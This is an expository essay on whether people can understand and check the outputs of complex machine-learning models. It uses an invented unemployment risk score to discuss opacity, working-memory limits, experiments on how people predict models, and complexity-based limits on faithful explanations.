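# Whether people can understand and check the outputs of models that combine more information than they can grasp

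## What makes a model's output intelligible?

In machine learning, a model is a function that a computer derives from data. It takes an input, such as the recorded facts about a person, and returns an output, such as a risk score, a label or a piece of text. Banks, public administrations and hospitals use models to make predictions about individuals. Many of these models combine more information than anyone can keep in mind at once. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much of a single output a person can still understand, and whether that is enough to check it. Engineers mostly call this problem interpretability or explainable AI, while philosophers of science tend to call it opacity.

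A model's input properties are the facts it uses about a person, such as their age, their postcode and whether they hold a driving licence. A person's profile is the set of their values for all these properties. In *Artificial intelligence and identity*, Bjerring and Busch (2024) argue that machine learning represents people as "statistical individuals", and that this differs a good deal from what we ordinarily mean by someone's identity.

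A model computes its output from its input using parameters, numbers that determine how much each value counts. A training program adjusts them automatically until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes how this works in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron computes one value from the values that reach it, and a weight on each connection determines how much that value counts in the next layer. Such models typically have millions of weights and the largest have trillions, too many for anyone to monitor during training or understand by inspecting them afterwards. Training also produces patterns inside the network that nobody defined in advance, called learned features. Together, the input properties and learned features make up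 the model's property set.

### A score for jobseekers

Suppose an employment office gives everyone who registers as unemployed a score that estimates the probability that they will still be out of work in twelve months. The score uses 50 yes-or-no properties, such as whether the person is over 50, whether their last job was in retail, and whether they were previously out of work for more than a year.

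This score is invented, but real offices have tried similar ones. Danish municipalities have tested algorithms that show a caseworker the words "increased risk of long-term unemployment" when they look up a client, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers take a stand on algorithm design for job centers*. The algorithms use data about gender, age, residence, education, income, ethnicity, illness and more. Bach and co-authors evaluated regression and machine-learning models for the same task on German administrative records. The meaning of such a score depends partly on how the predicted outcome is defined, which the model's parameters don't reveal. Researchers at Copenhagen Business School point out that most of these tools estimate the chance of staying unemployed beyond six or sometimes twelve months, and usually count any job, of any length, as a successful exit. A caseworker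 who does not know this will misread the score even if they can see every weight in the model.

The simplest version of the invented score is a points table. Each property $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{50}x_{50}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The starting value $b$ is the same for everybody and brings the number of parameters to 51. The second formula turns the total $s$ into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1. If $b$ is −2.0 and the yes answers of a jobseeker named Karin add up to 2.5, her total is 0.5 and her estimated risk is 62%. The office sends everyone above 50% on an intensive course, so Karin has to attend.

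The printed table is a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves on all inputs. A local explanation covers one output, or the model's behaviour near one input. For Karin, it might be that the earlier year without work added 0.9 to the total, and that without it the estimate would have been 40%. With a points table, anyone can work out the local explanation from the global one. If the office instead trained a neural network on the same 50 properties, a complete list of its weights would still determine every output, but Karin could not find out from reading the list what her earlier unemployment contributed.

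### Predicting, tracing, giving reasons, contesting

People who call an output intelligible may have any of four abilities in mind:

- to *predict* it, that is, to say from a profile what the model will return;
- to *trace* it, following the steps from profile to output and checking each one;
- to *give the reasons* for it, naming the facts that explain the output and saying why they bear on the matter;
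- to *contest* it, showing that it is wrong or rests on something that should not count.

Which of these is important depends on who is asking. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) says that the people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended, while the people it decides about are more likely to ask whether they were treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that someone who wants to challenge or appeal a particular decision may need to know how it was made.

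A person can have some of the four abilities without the others. A caseworker who has watched the network score thousands of clients may predict the next result very well without being able to follow a single step of the computation. Her predictions will probably be worst for unusual clients, where a check is most useful. A clerk with the points table can correctly retrace Karin's 62% with a pencil and a calculator, but he can't tell her from the table why having no driving licence adds 0.4.

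A labour-market researcher could supply one. The vacancies in Karin's district are on industrial estates without a bus service, so people who cannot drive take longer to find work. That is a good reason, but the researcher can give it without having seen the model, and the network may have reached its result for Karin in some other way. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does, so the researcher's explanation can be sensible about the labour market and still be unfaithful to the model.

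Contesting an output can require very little. Karin asks for her file and finds that it still lists her as having no licence, although she passed her driving test in the spring. She can point this out without knowing the model's weights or having a theory of the labour market. The correction takes 0.4 off her total but leaves her at 52%, still above the line. If the wrong entry had been the earlier year without work, correcting it would have brought her down to 40% and out of the course. The file is enough to find an error, but somebody has to trace the score or run it again to learn whether the error matters. Karin could also follow every step, accept every reason, find every entry correct and still believe that she is an exception, and nothing in the table would give her a way to show it.

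### Opacity

The most widely cited definition of opacity, the obstacle to intelligibility, comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every "epistemically relevant" element of it, roughly every element that bears on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

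The plain version of the definition is easy to satisfy, because nearly everything is opaque to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) gives the processes in the reader's own computer and the binding of books as examples. The points table is opaque to Karin until the office prints her a copy and someone explains it to her.

Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. He sees some likeness to large research projects, where the work is divided so that no one person understands the whole, but thinks the source of the opacity is very different. If a network performs a billion multiplications for one output, a person checking one per second, day and night,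 would need almost 32 years. The philosopher Ramón Alvarado, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers essential opacity different in kind from ordinary opacity because it comes from the nature of the agent rather than the agent's circumstances. On his view, a process that is essentially opaque to one human being is therefore opaque to all.

Under this definition, the network's score for Karin is impossible to understand only if the multiplications are the relevant elements, and the definition leaves that largely open. Humphreys says that relevance depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader treats a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to keep. Similarly, if a few facts settled whether Karin's estimate deserves belief, a checker could skip the billion multiplications. Whether such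 a short account of a large model can be accurate depends partly on mathematics and partly on what the account is for. Alvarado thinks that opacity matters most when someone wants to know how a system fails, and a summary that is right about most clients could easily leave out the failures.

Eric Schliesser, on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), paraphrases the idea more practically, as a decision-maker's inability to survey the steps of a process in time. In a later post there, he applies it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He writes that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output in real time, and that it is far from obvious that they could always do so afterwards. On this reading, even the points table may be opaque to a caseworker who sees a new client every ten minutes.

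Human limits are only one source of opacity. Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms, which Facchini and Termine list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at scale. Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a blog that popularised the distinction, calls them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic, and credits Burrell with separating forms that earlier debate had often confused. They call for different remedies. If the company that sold Karin's office the score keeps the weights secret, it needs to disclose them. If the office publishes the table and Karin doesn't know what an exponential function is, she needs a lesson or a friend who knows statistics. If the office switches to the network, she and her friend won't be able to understand it even with the full list of weights. Only opacity from scale could be essential in Humphreys' sense. It is also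 the form that an office may accept willingly, since mathematical optimisation and human interpretability conflict in machine learning, a point for which Hajo Greif cites Burrell in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*.

Greif argues that opacity is a relation between a process and a person, and that it comes in degrees. It varies between individuals because they know different things and want different things from a model, often with no common standard for what they ought to know. It also depends on the amount and complexity of information that humans in general can process. Calling opacity "essential" therefore means that people have no realistic way to overcome their limits, not that opacity is a feature of the machine alone or would hold in every possible world. Greif finds that much of the literature also treats opacity as relative, in a narrower or wider sense, and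 reports that Tomsett and colleagues consider this relativity the main reason AI practitioners cannot agree on what opacity means.

This seems right, and it means that "the model is opaque" is incomplete unless we say to whom and for what purpose. Treating opacity as a matter of degree also corrects an awkward feature of Humphreys' definition, which puts a clerk who knows 45 of the 51 parameters in the same class as one who knows none, provided the missing six are relevant. Humphreys notes in a footnote that readers can easily construct definitions of partial and full opacity.

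### Four ways in which a property set defeats a person

The phrase "too complex to understand" covers several different difficulties. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. They define inscrutability in terms of rules that are complex, numerous and interdependent, a definition Strandburg quotes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* (2019). Either the number of rules or their interdependence can be enough to make a model hard to understand.

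If the points table grows from 50 rows to 5,000 and nothing else changes, each row is as clear as before, and a patient clerk can still trace any output. But nobody can scan the table and say what sort of client scores high. Psychologists have measured how many properties a person can combine unaided, and 5,000 is clearly too many.

Interactions between properties make outputs hard to understand even in much smaller sets. Suppose that having no licence adds 0.4 for people in villages, but nothing for people in town or for villagers who live with someone who drives. How much the licence counts then depends on the rest of the profile. With ten properties, a model free to use every combination could assign a separate value to each of 1,024 profiles. With fifty, there are 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and $2^{50}$ profiles, about 1.1 quadrillion. Tracing one output may remain easy, since a single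 profile takes a single path through the rules, but predicting the next one is hard because what a caseworker learned from the last client may not apply.

A property set may also contain properties that have no name. Suppose the network has learned a feature that is active for Karin and a few thousand other clients. Some are 55 and some are 23, some come from retail and some from nursing, and no caseworker who reads through the list can name what they share. Even a score with the single rule "if feature 318 is active, high risk", which would be easy to trace once somebody had computed the feature, would give Karin no reason that she could repeat to anyone. Greif draws here on the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. The two often occur together but need not, and learning more about how a model operates may not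 reveal what it represents.

Finally, a property can be single, named and easy to trace and still seem irrelevant. Suppose clients who submit the registration form after ten at night stay unemployed longer, and the points table therefore adds 0.3 for a late form. Karin fully understands this rule, but neither she nor the caseworker can see why it should count against her. Selbst and Barocas call such a rule nonintuitive, and better technical explanations of the model do not solve this problem. They argue that people normally use intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them, whereas machine learning is often valued for finding relationships that defy intuition. They would therefore look beyond the model to how it was developed. For Karin's score, that means asking who decided to include the time stamp, which past clients supplied the training data, and why a job of any length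 counted as success.

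## How many properties can a person combine?

Someone who combines facts in their head depends on working memory, the small store that keeps information ready while they use it. The psychologist George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) gave the best-known estimate of its size and compared experiments on judgement with experiments on memory. In the judgement experiments, listeners heard a tone and had to identify it from a set they had learned. As the set grew, they made more mistakes, and the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits per judgement. One bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so 2.5 bits means telling about six tones apart ($2^{2.5} \approx 5.7$). In the memory experiments, people could repeat lists of around seven items.

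The numbers are close, but judgement is limited by the amount of information, while memory is limited by the number of items, which Miller called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each one carries. Most people can't repeat the twelve digits 106617891945 after one hearing, but someone who recognises the dates 1066, 1789 and 1945 has only three chunks to remember.

Nelson Cowan has argued since 2001 that the underlying capacity is closer to four. In *The Magical Mystery Four* he puts it at three to five meaningful items for young adults, and distinguishes it from the ability to repeat a list, which varies with the task. In an experiment by Chen and Cowan, participants learned some word pairs until each pair became a single unit. They then tried to remember lists while repeating the word "the" aloud, which stopped them from rehearsing. They remembered about three units whether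 these were single words or learned pairs, so they recalled roughly twice as many words when the units were pairs.

Chunking therefore lets a person combine more information without combining more pieces. An experienced caseworker may see a client who is over 50, lives in a village and cannot drive as one familiar type. But she then thinks about the type rather than its parts, so to say what would change if this client learned to drive, she has to consider those parts separately again.

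A person can work through a long list despite limited working memory if each row's contribution doesn't depend on the other rows. For example, a clerk tracing a points table of 5,000 rows needs to hold only the running total and the next weight in mind.

### Why interactions are worse than long lists

When properties interact, a person has to consider them together. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips therefore proposed measuring mental capacity by the complexity of the relations someone can handle, rather than by the number of items. Halford and three other colleagues looked for the limit of that capacity in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005).

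The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). They received bar graphs showing how several variables interacted, along with incomplete written descriptions, and had to complete the descriptions so that they matched the graphs. A made-up medical example gives an idea of the difficulty:

- *Two variables:* a painkiller beats a placebo by more in women than in men.
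- *Three:* that difference between the sexes is larger in people over 60.
- *Four:* the effect of age on the difference between the sexes is weaker in smokers.
- *Five:* smoking weakens it only when people take the drug in the evening.

Most readers will be able to picture the second line but will have to read the third more than once. In the experiment, people were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way ones. One participant said of the four-way problems that "everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his colleagues concluded that people can process about four variables at most.

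This study was small and tested unaided reasoning. A clerk with the rules on paper could work through a five-way interaction line by line. The limit applies to grasping the whole pattern at once, which a person must do to predict outputs in general or to explain why a rule makes sense. Halford also warned that people given a task beyond the limit may switch to a simplified version that leaves something out. He thought this most likely under time pressure and with unusual combinations of circumstances.

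There are also far more possible interactions than properties. Besides the 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples mentioned earlier, 50 properties form 230,300 groups of four. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need about 20 hours for the pairs, eight working weeks for the triples and 96 working weeks for the groups of four. A single group of four is about the most Halford's participants could manage. If the office doubled the number of properties to 100, a points table would take twice as long to add up, but there would be about eight times as many triples. A trained model may ignore most of these combinations, but the reviewer can't know which ones without some way of inspecting the model.

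### People predicting small models

These laboratory limits suggest that people should cope well with a model that has few properties and no interactions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Everyone saw eight facts about each flat, but for some participants the model used only two of them, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it used all eight. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its output. The researchers kept the predictions the same across the groups for almost every flat, so that differences in behaviour would come from how they presented the model.

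In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. People who could see the weights of the two-property model came closest, as the researchers expected. People who could see all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it came out the same way in both experiments. Eight visible weights were apparently enough to confuse people, even though the model was a plain sum without interactions.

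The experiments also tested whether participants would notice a mistake. The two-property model added \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot, then subtracted \$260,000. It predicted \$1,516,000 for an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which was much too high for such an odd layout. Participants set their estimates below the model's, but by a smaller amount if they could see its weights. The second experiment replicated this result with prices closer to the American average.

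The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants had priced every flat themselves before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, except among people who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights overloaded people, so they didn't notice what was strange about the flat. In the first two experiments, people had also just guessed the model's high prediction, which may have raised their own estimates.

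All of this evidence comes from one team, which studied one kind of model and one housing market, so it would be useful for others to repeat the work. Weights may still help people find errors. The researchers used the large weight on bathrooms to work out which flats would mislead the model, but they had time and were looking for a failure, while the participants were trying to price a flat.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the explanation instead of the model. They wrote lists of rules for choosing meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The lists had two, five or ten lines in one set of experiments, and one, three or five newly defined concepts in another. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the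 alien would change the recommendation.

Each extra line added about one second to response time, although this effect was statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Each new concept added about six seconds. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the list named and defined the concepts separately than when it left them inside longer rules. So chunking doesn't always help. A chunk saves effort when the reader already knows it, but a new definition is one more thing to learn. A feature a model has learned may well pose the same problem when someone has just labelled it.

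Lage and colleagues found that longer or more complicated rules did not significantly reduce accuracy. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), likewise found that difficulty mainly slowed people down. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. A caseworker with ten minutes per client might make mistakes instead of slowing down. Even these participants were less accurate on the questions about changing one fact, which a person might ask after finding an error in their file.

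People may not notice when an explanation has failed to help them. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people interpreted heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image according to how much they contributed to a network's classification. Their accuracy averaged 51%, while their confidence averaged 73%. The study compared colour schemes and did not vary the number of properties, so it can't confirm the earlier results, but it is a reason not to rely on people's reports that they have understood.

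### Twenty-five feed algorithms

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that a neural network with billions of weights can be predictable even if eight weights are already too many for a person to combine. They reason that people can predict a model without imitating its computation. For example, most people could guess whether a large language model will classify a post as political without knowing how it does so.

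According to their theory, people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it is *available*, *compact* and *aligned*. An algorithm is available if the concept behind it comes readily to mind when someone looks at its results. It is compact if it follows one unified concept rather than several that don't belong together, and aligned if it applies the concept the way the person would. All three criteria depend on the audience. For example, a rule based on hate-speech law may be compact for a lawyer but seem like several unrelated concepts to everyone else.

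To test the theory, the researchers built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and classified each one by the three criteria. Five algorithms met all of them, and the others failed at least one:

| Criteria | Examples of ranking rules |
|---|---|
| All three met | Most likes; most recent; most toxic; best written |
| Not available | Highest share of commas among the punctuation; highest share of odd digits in the counts of likes and views |
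| Not compact | Likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views |
| Not aligned | Most caring, as scored by a mediocre language model; most likes, with some posts swapped at random |

Some of the rules that met all three criteria needed a lot of computation, whereas counting commas needs almost none. For example, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o scored the quality of the writing, and a deep-learning system used in content moderation scored toxicity.

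Each of the 1,250 American participants saw one algorithm, with about 50 people per algorithm. Nobody told them the rule. They spent at least a minute studying a feed of twelve or more posts, half ranked very high and half very low. They then saw ten pairs of new posts, chose which post in each pair the algorithm would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback, and participants received a small payment for every correct answer beyond 15.

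People's accuracy averaged 85% for the algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% for the rest, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest accuracy for any algorithm in the first group was 79.6%, and the highest in the second was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two criteria brought no statistically significant improvement. Computational size alone does not make an algorithm hard to predict, since people did well with rules that ran on enormous networks but mostly failed to predict the comma rule, which is very short.

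The participants' descriptions of the rule explain part of the gap. Only 133 participants described a rule that matched the algorithm closely or completely, and all but eight of them had an algorithm that met the three criteria. People whose description matched completely got 97.5% of the pairs right, so the difficulty was mostly in discovering the rule, not applying it. If an office's ranking rule is simple but unexpected, publishing it could presumably remove much of that difficulty.

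People who could not find the rule usually guessed something obvious. When the algorithm did not use likes, views or other engagement, 44% thought that it did. More than 50 participants started with a simple theory and added properties when the practice questions proved them wrong, usually without saying how the properties combined. Such theories are hard to refute and not much use for predicting the next pair. One participant ended up with views, retweets, the date and whether the post was about Trump or Biden.

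The evidence that all three criteria are strictly necessary is weaker. The researchers classified the algorithms themselves, and the boundaries are not sharp. In an earlier run, people predicted a ranking by the ratio of likes to views better than they should have under the theory. A follow-up traced this to other patterns in the posts that happened to give the same ranking. The researchers then left the ratio out of the new set, partly because it was unclear whether a rule with two properties counts as compact. Popowski and colleagues see no obvious cutoff for how many properties a compact rule can have. Alignment is also close to what the experiment measures, because someone who has recognised the concept and would apply it as the algorithm does will nearly always predict the algorithm's output correctly.

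Alignment may be the hardest criterion to meet for a model that makes predictions about people. A caseworker can easily predict a risk score that ranks clients by her own idea of who is hard to place. But offices adopt such models partly in the hope that they will pick up something caseworkers miss, and whenever a model does this, its ranking departs from her idea.

The test was also easier than most real checks. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Telling these apart is weak evidence that a person could predict which side of a cut-off a borderline client will fall on. The posts were all political, the rules stayed fixed, and none adapted to the individual user.

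The experiment mainly measured whether people could predict a ranking, which they could do without knowing the reasons for it. About 8% of participants got at least 80% of the pairs right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the algorithm. One woman put the post with fewer words on top and scored 87%, although her algorithm ranked by likes, retweets and views. Her rule worked well for the posts in the experiment, but she would have given the wrong reason to someone who asked why their post was at the bottom. Popowski and colleagues accept that explaining outputs and detecting errors have different requirements, and that detecting errors often requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model.

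## Can a short account of a large model be true?

Reviewers who can't grasp a model with millions of weights may ask for a summary. It has to be short enough to understand but also faithful to the model, or the reviewers will be checking something else. Social scientists call a version of this conflict Bonini's paradox, after the business scholar Charles Bonini. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes harder to understand. Two recent papers try to state the conflict mathematically, and both measure explanations by the length of computer programs.

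### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a small model uses ten yes-or-no properties and returns either "high risk" or "low risk". Listing its answers for all 1,024 possible profiles takes 1,024 bits. But if the model returns "high risk" whenever at least six properties are yes, the Python expression `sum(x)>=6` gives the same answers. It has nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits each, so the model's complexity, measured in Python, is at most about 72 bits.

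If someone had tossed a coin for each profile instead, the list would almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. There are $2^{1024}$ ways to fill in the list but fewer than $2^{1001}$ programs of 1,000 bits or less, so fewer than one list in eight million can be produced by a program that short.

Complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program in one language can run in another with the help of a translator. More seriously, no method can compute complexity in general. A short program gives an upper limit, but we usually can't rule out that a shorter one exists. The size of a neural network is also only an upper limit, since a network with a million weights could compute the at-least-six rule, which has very low complexity.

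### Wrong on at least one input

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function $f$ and an explanation as a second function $g$ that approximates it. Rao sets a threshold $k$ for the complexity that people can understand, and defines the explanation error as the smallest error that any explanation within the threshold can achieve:

$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\min_{K(g)\le k}\mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

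Here $K(g)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the explanation $g$, and $\mathcal{E}(f,g)$ measures how far the explanation's outputs are from those of the model $f$, either on the worst input or on average over the inputs that occur.

According to Rao's main theorem, an explanation that is simpler than the model by more than a constant must differ from it on at least one input. To see why, suppose a model has a complexity of 1,000 bits and a 500-bit program matches it on every input. Then this program computes the model, so the model's complexity is at most 500 bits, which contradicts the assumption.

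The theorem is true almost by definition, and it doesn't imply that the error is large. Suppose Karin's office keeps its points table of 50 properties but programs the computer to reverse the decision for one arbitrary profile. Specifying the exception takes about 50 bits, so the altered model will normally be more complex than the table. The table is then a simpler explanation of the altered model, and it is wrong about one profile in 1.1 quadrillion.

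Rao derives a minimum for the worst-case error, but this is only the smallest possible gap between one of the model's outputs and any other value. If the model returns whole percentages, the minimum is one percentage point, however much more complex the model is than the explanation. Rao nevertheless uses this result to claim that the error stops being negligible as the difference in complexity grows, and uses that claim to argue that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. Rao's theorem doesn't connect the size of the error to the difference in complexity, as this argument requires.

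Rao also concludes that the complexity of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of properties. The method behind this works for any smooth model, meaning one whose output changes only gradually with its inputs. It divides the range of each property into intervals and records one output for each combination. With ten intervals per property, two properties need 100 recorded outputs and fifty need $10^{50}$. This is an upper limit, and many models need far less. For example, a points table for 50 properties has only 51 numbers. Rao also gives a lower limit, worded to apply to every smooth model. That can't hold, because a model that returns 30% for everybody is smooth, and one line of code reproduces it exactly.

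The extension of the main theorem to average error also has a gap. Some inputs may never occur, and a program that matches the model on all the others has an average error of zero. Rao argues that such a program can't be simpler than the model, because if it were, we could add corrections for the inputs that never occur and get a description of the model shorter than the shortest one. But the corrections may be so long that the resulting description isn't shorter.

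The small model with ten properties gives a counterexample. Suppose the first property is whether the person has registered as unemployed, which is yes for every client. Then only 512 of the 1,024 profiles can occur. Suppose also that the model follows the at-least-six rule for these 512, and that its answers for the other 512 were set by coin tosses. The model as a whole will almost certainly have a complexity of around 500 bits, yet the 72-bit rule gives the correct output for every client.

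This is encouraging for anyone who wants a short explanation. Even if the office has a million clients, each with a different profile, those profiles are only about one in a billion of the ones that 50 properties allow. Much of a network's complexity may therefore concern profiles that no client has. A later theorem of Rao's fits this view. Rao calculates that if a smooth model takes 1,000 inputs but the actual data lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the upper limit is 10 rather than 1,000.

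A summary with a low average error can still be wrong about Karin. The office can check this by running the summary and the model on her profile. If the outputs differ, the summary cannot explain her result. Even if they match, the model may have produced its output in a different way from the one the summary describes. Rao proves separately that an account of the model's behaviour near one input can be much shorter than an account of the whole model.

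### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider models whose outputs may be partly random, such as chatbots and image generators. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret its explanation, and the explanation is completely faithful.

They count an explanation as completely faithful only if a fixed computer program can read it and calculate the model's probability for every possible answer, to any precision. In place of interpretability, they use a weaker condition, that the explanation is short. They assume that people can't understand an explanation that is too long, so they can show that no completely faithful explanation is interpretable by proving that none is short.

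Let $Q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$ for the input $x$. Let $\ell_x$ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model behaves on $x$, and let $C(y\mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ when it receives $x$. With $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the inputs and answers that occur, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)]+\mathbb{E}[\ell_X+2\log_2(\ell_X+1)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)]+c$$

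The first term is the expected log perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts. It is 0 bits if the model always gives the right answer a probability of one, and 3 bits if that probability is always one in eight. The second term is the length of the explanation plus a small logarithmic addition. The constant $c$ is the same for all models, inputs and answers.

The proof can be pictured as one person sending the answer to another when both know the question. The sender first transmits the explanation, which the receiver uses to calculate how likely each answer is. Both then use a standard code that gives likely answers short code words, so the right answer takes about $-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)$ bits. The logarithmic term covers the extra bits needed to mark where the explanation ends. The explanation and the code word together are enough to produce the answer, so their combined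 length is at least that of the shortest program that does so, up to a constant.

If the answers have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's expected log perplexity is 1,000 bits, the explanations must average roughly 9,000 bits. At seven bits per character, this is about 1,300 characters, or half a page.

Suzuki and Wang's own example is much more daunting. The weights and code of a language model are together a completely faithful explanation of it. A model with 7 billion weights, which they call extremely small by 2026 standards, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. They estimate that someone reading day and night at a normal speed would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading this model would take 14 years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

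But 56 billion bits is the length of one faithful explanation, and nobody has shown that it is the shortest. The inequality can't show this for ordinary answers, because a program can contain the answer it prints. $C(y\mid x)$ is therefore never much larger than the length of the answer, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the explanation of any single output, up to a constant. This raises the requirement only to about the length of the most complex answer.

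The result is stronger if we treat many questions as one input and all their answers as one output. Suppose a model can correctly give the seven-digit telephone numbers of 10,000 people, which follow no pattern. Together the numbers have 70,000 digits, so by the inequality a faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on the whole list needs about 233,000 bits. This is unsurprising, since the explanation would have to contain all the numbers.

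### When the answer is yes or no

Karin's office wants a yes or no answer to whether she will still be out of work in twelve months. A program that always prints "yes" is very short, and so is one that always prints "no". $C(y\mid x)$ is therefore at most a small constant, whether the model uses 50 properties or 50 million, and the inequality sets no meaningful minimum for the length of an explanation in this case. The theorem leaves open whether Karin's output has a faithful one-line explanation when the model combines more information than anyone can grasp.

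The office could again combine many cases, such as the outcomes of 20,000 past clients. A list of 20,000 yes-or-no answers can have a complexity of up to about 20,000 bits. But part of that complexity will come from chance, since two people with identical profiles may have different outcomes. Chance alone doesn't force an explanation to be long. Suzuki and Wang show this by replacing complexity with entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about the answer once the input is known. The log perplexity is always at least as large as the entropy, so the inequality would hold even with an explanation of length zero. An explanation has to be long only if the model has learned something about the answers that has no short description, as with the telephone numbers.

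How much of this there is in unemployment records, or in language, is an open empirical question. Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program could write like a large language model. Their evidence is that text generation did not work well before such models existed.

They conclude that in most applications people should give up on completely faithful explanations and explain only the parts that matter for the purpose. This seems sensible for chatbots. They also want AI governance to assume that explanations are always incomplete. This goes too far, because that assumption would cover yes-or-no decisions, for which their theorem gives no reason to expect a long explanation.

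### Using a simple model in the first place

Both papers are about short explanations of models that may be large. The points table is short, and it is completely faithful if the office uses the table itself to make its decisions. Rao lists limiting model complexity as one of three possible policies, while Suzuki and Wang expect a simpler substitute to perform worse in a complex environment.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful properties. One of her examples is a list of three rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone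 with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) offers an explanation for such cases. For many datasets, many different models are nearly as accurate as the best one. Together they are called a Rashomon set. If this set is large enough, and simple models are spread evenly enough among all possible models, the set will contain at least one simple model, just as a large enough circle on squared paper always contains a corner of the grid. The size of a Rashomon set is usually hard to measure, but Semenova and her co-authors found that different learning algorithms tended to perform similarly on datasets with large sets. Similar results from several algorithms are therefore a hint that it's worth looking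 for a simple model.

This evidence mostly concerns tables of meaningful properties, such as age and number of prior offences. It may not extend to images, where a single pixel means little on its own, or to conversation, which nobody has reproduced with a points table.

A simple model may do better later even where a flexible one is clearly more accurate on past data. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) compare how two kinds of model perform when moved to a new hospital, region or period. One is a linear model, which is a weighted sum, and the other is a flexible model that also learns interactions and thresholds. The flexible model has a larger error in the new setting if these extra patterns carry over too weakly.

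Suppose the office adds up percentage points to estimate a client's risk. In the old district, villagers without a driving licence and townspeople with one have a risk 10 points higher than the sum, while the other two groups have a risk 10 points lower. All four groups are equally large. A network learns this pattern, but the sum leaves it out. If the pattern shifts risks by 3 points in a new district, the network is off by 7 points and the sum by 3. If it shifts them by 8 points, the network is off by 2 and the sum by 8. The two are equally accurate if the pattern shifts risks by 5 points, half as much as in the old district.

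The general formula, where $R$ is the average squared error in the new place, is

$$R(\text{flexible})-R(\text{linear})=\lVert g_s\rVert^2-2\langle g_s,g_t\rangle$$

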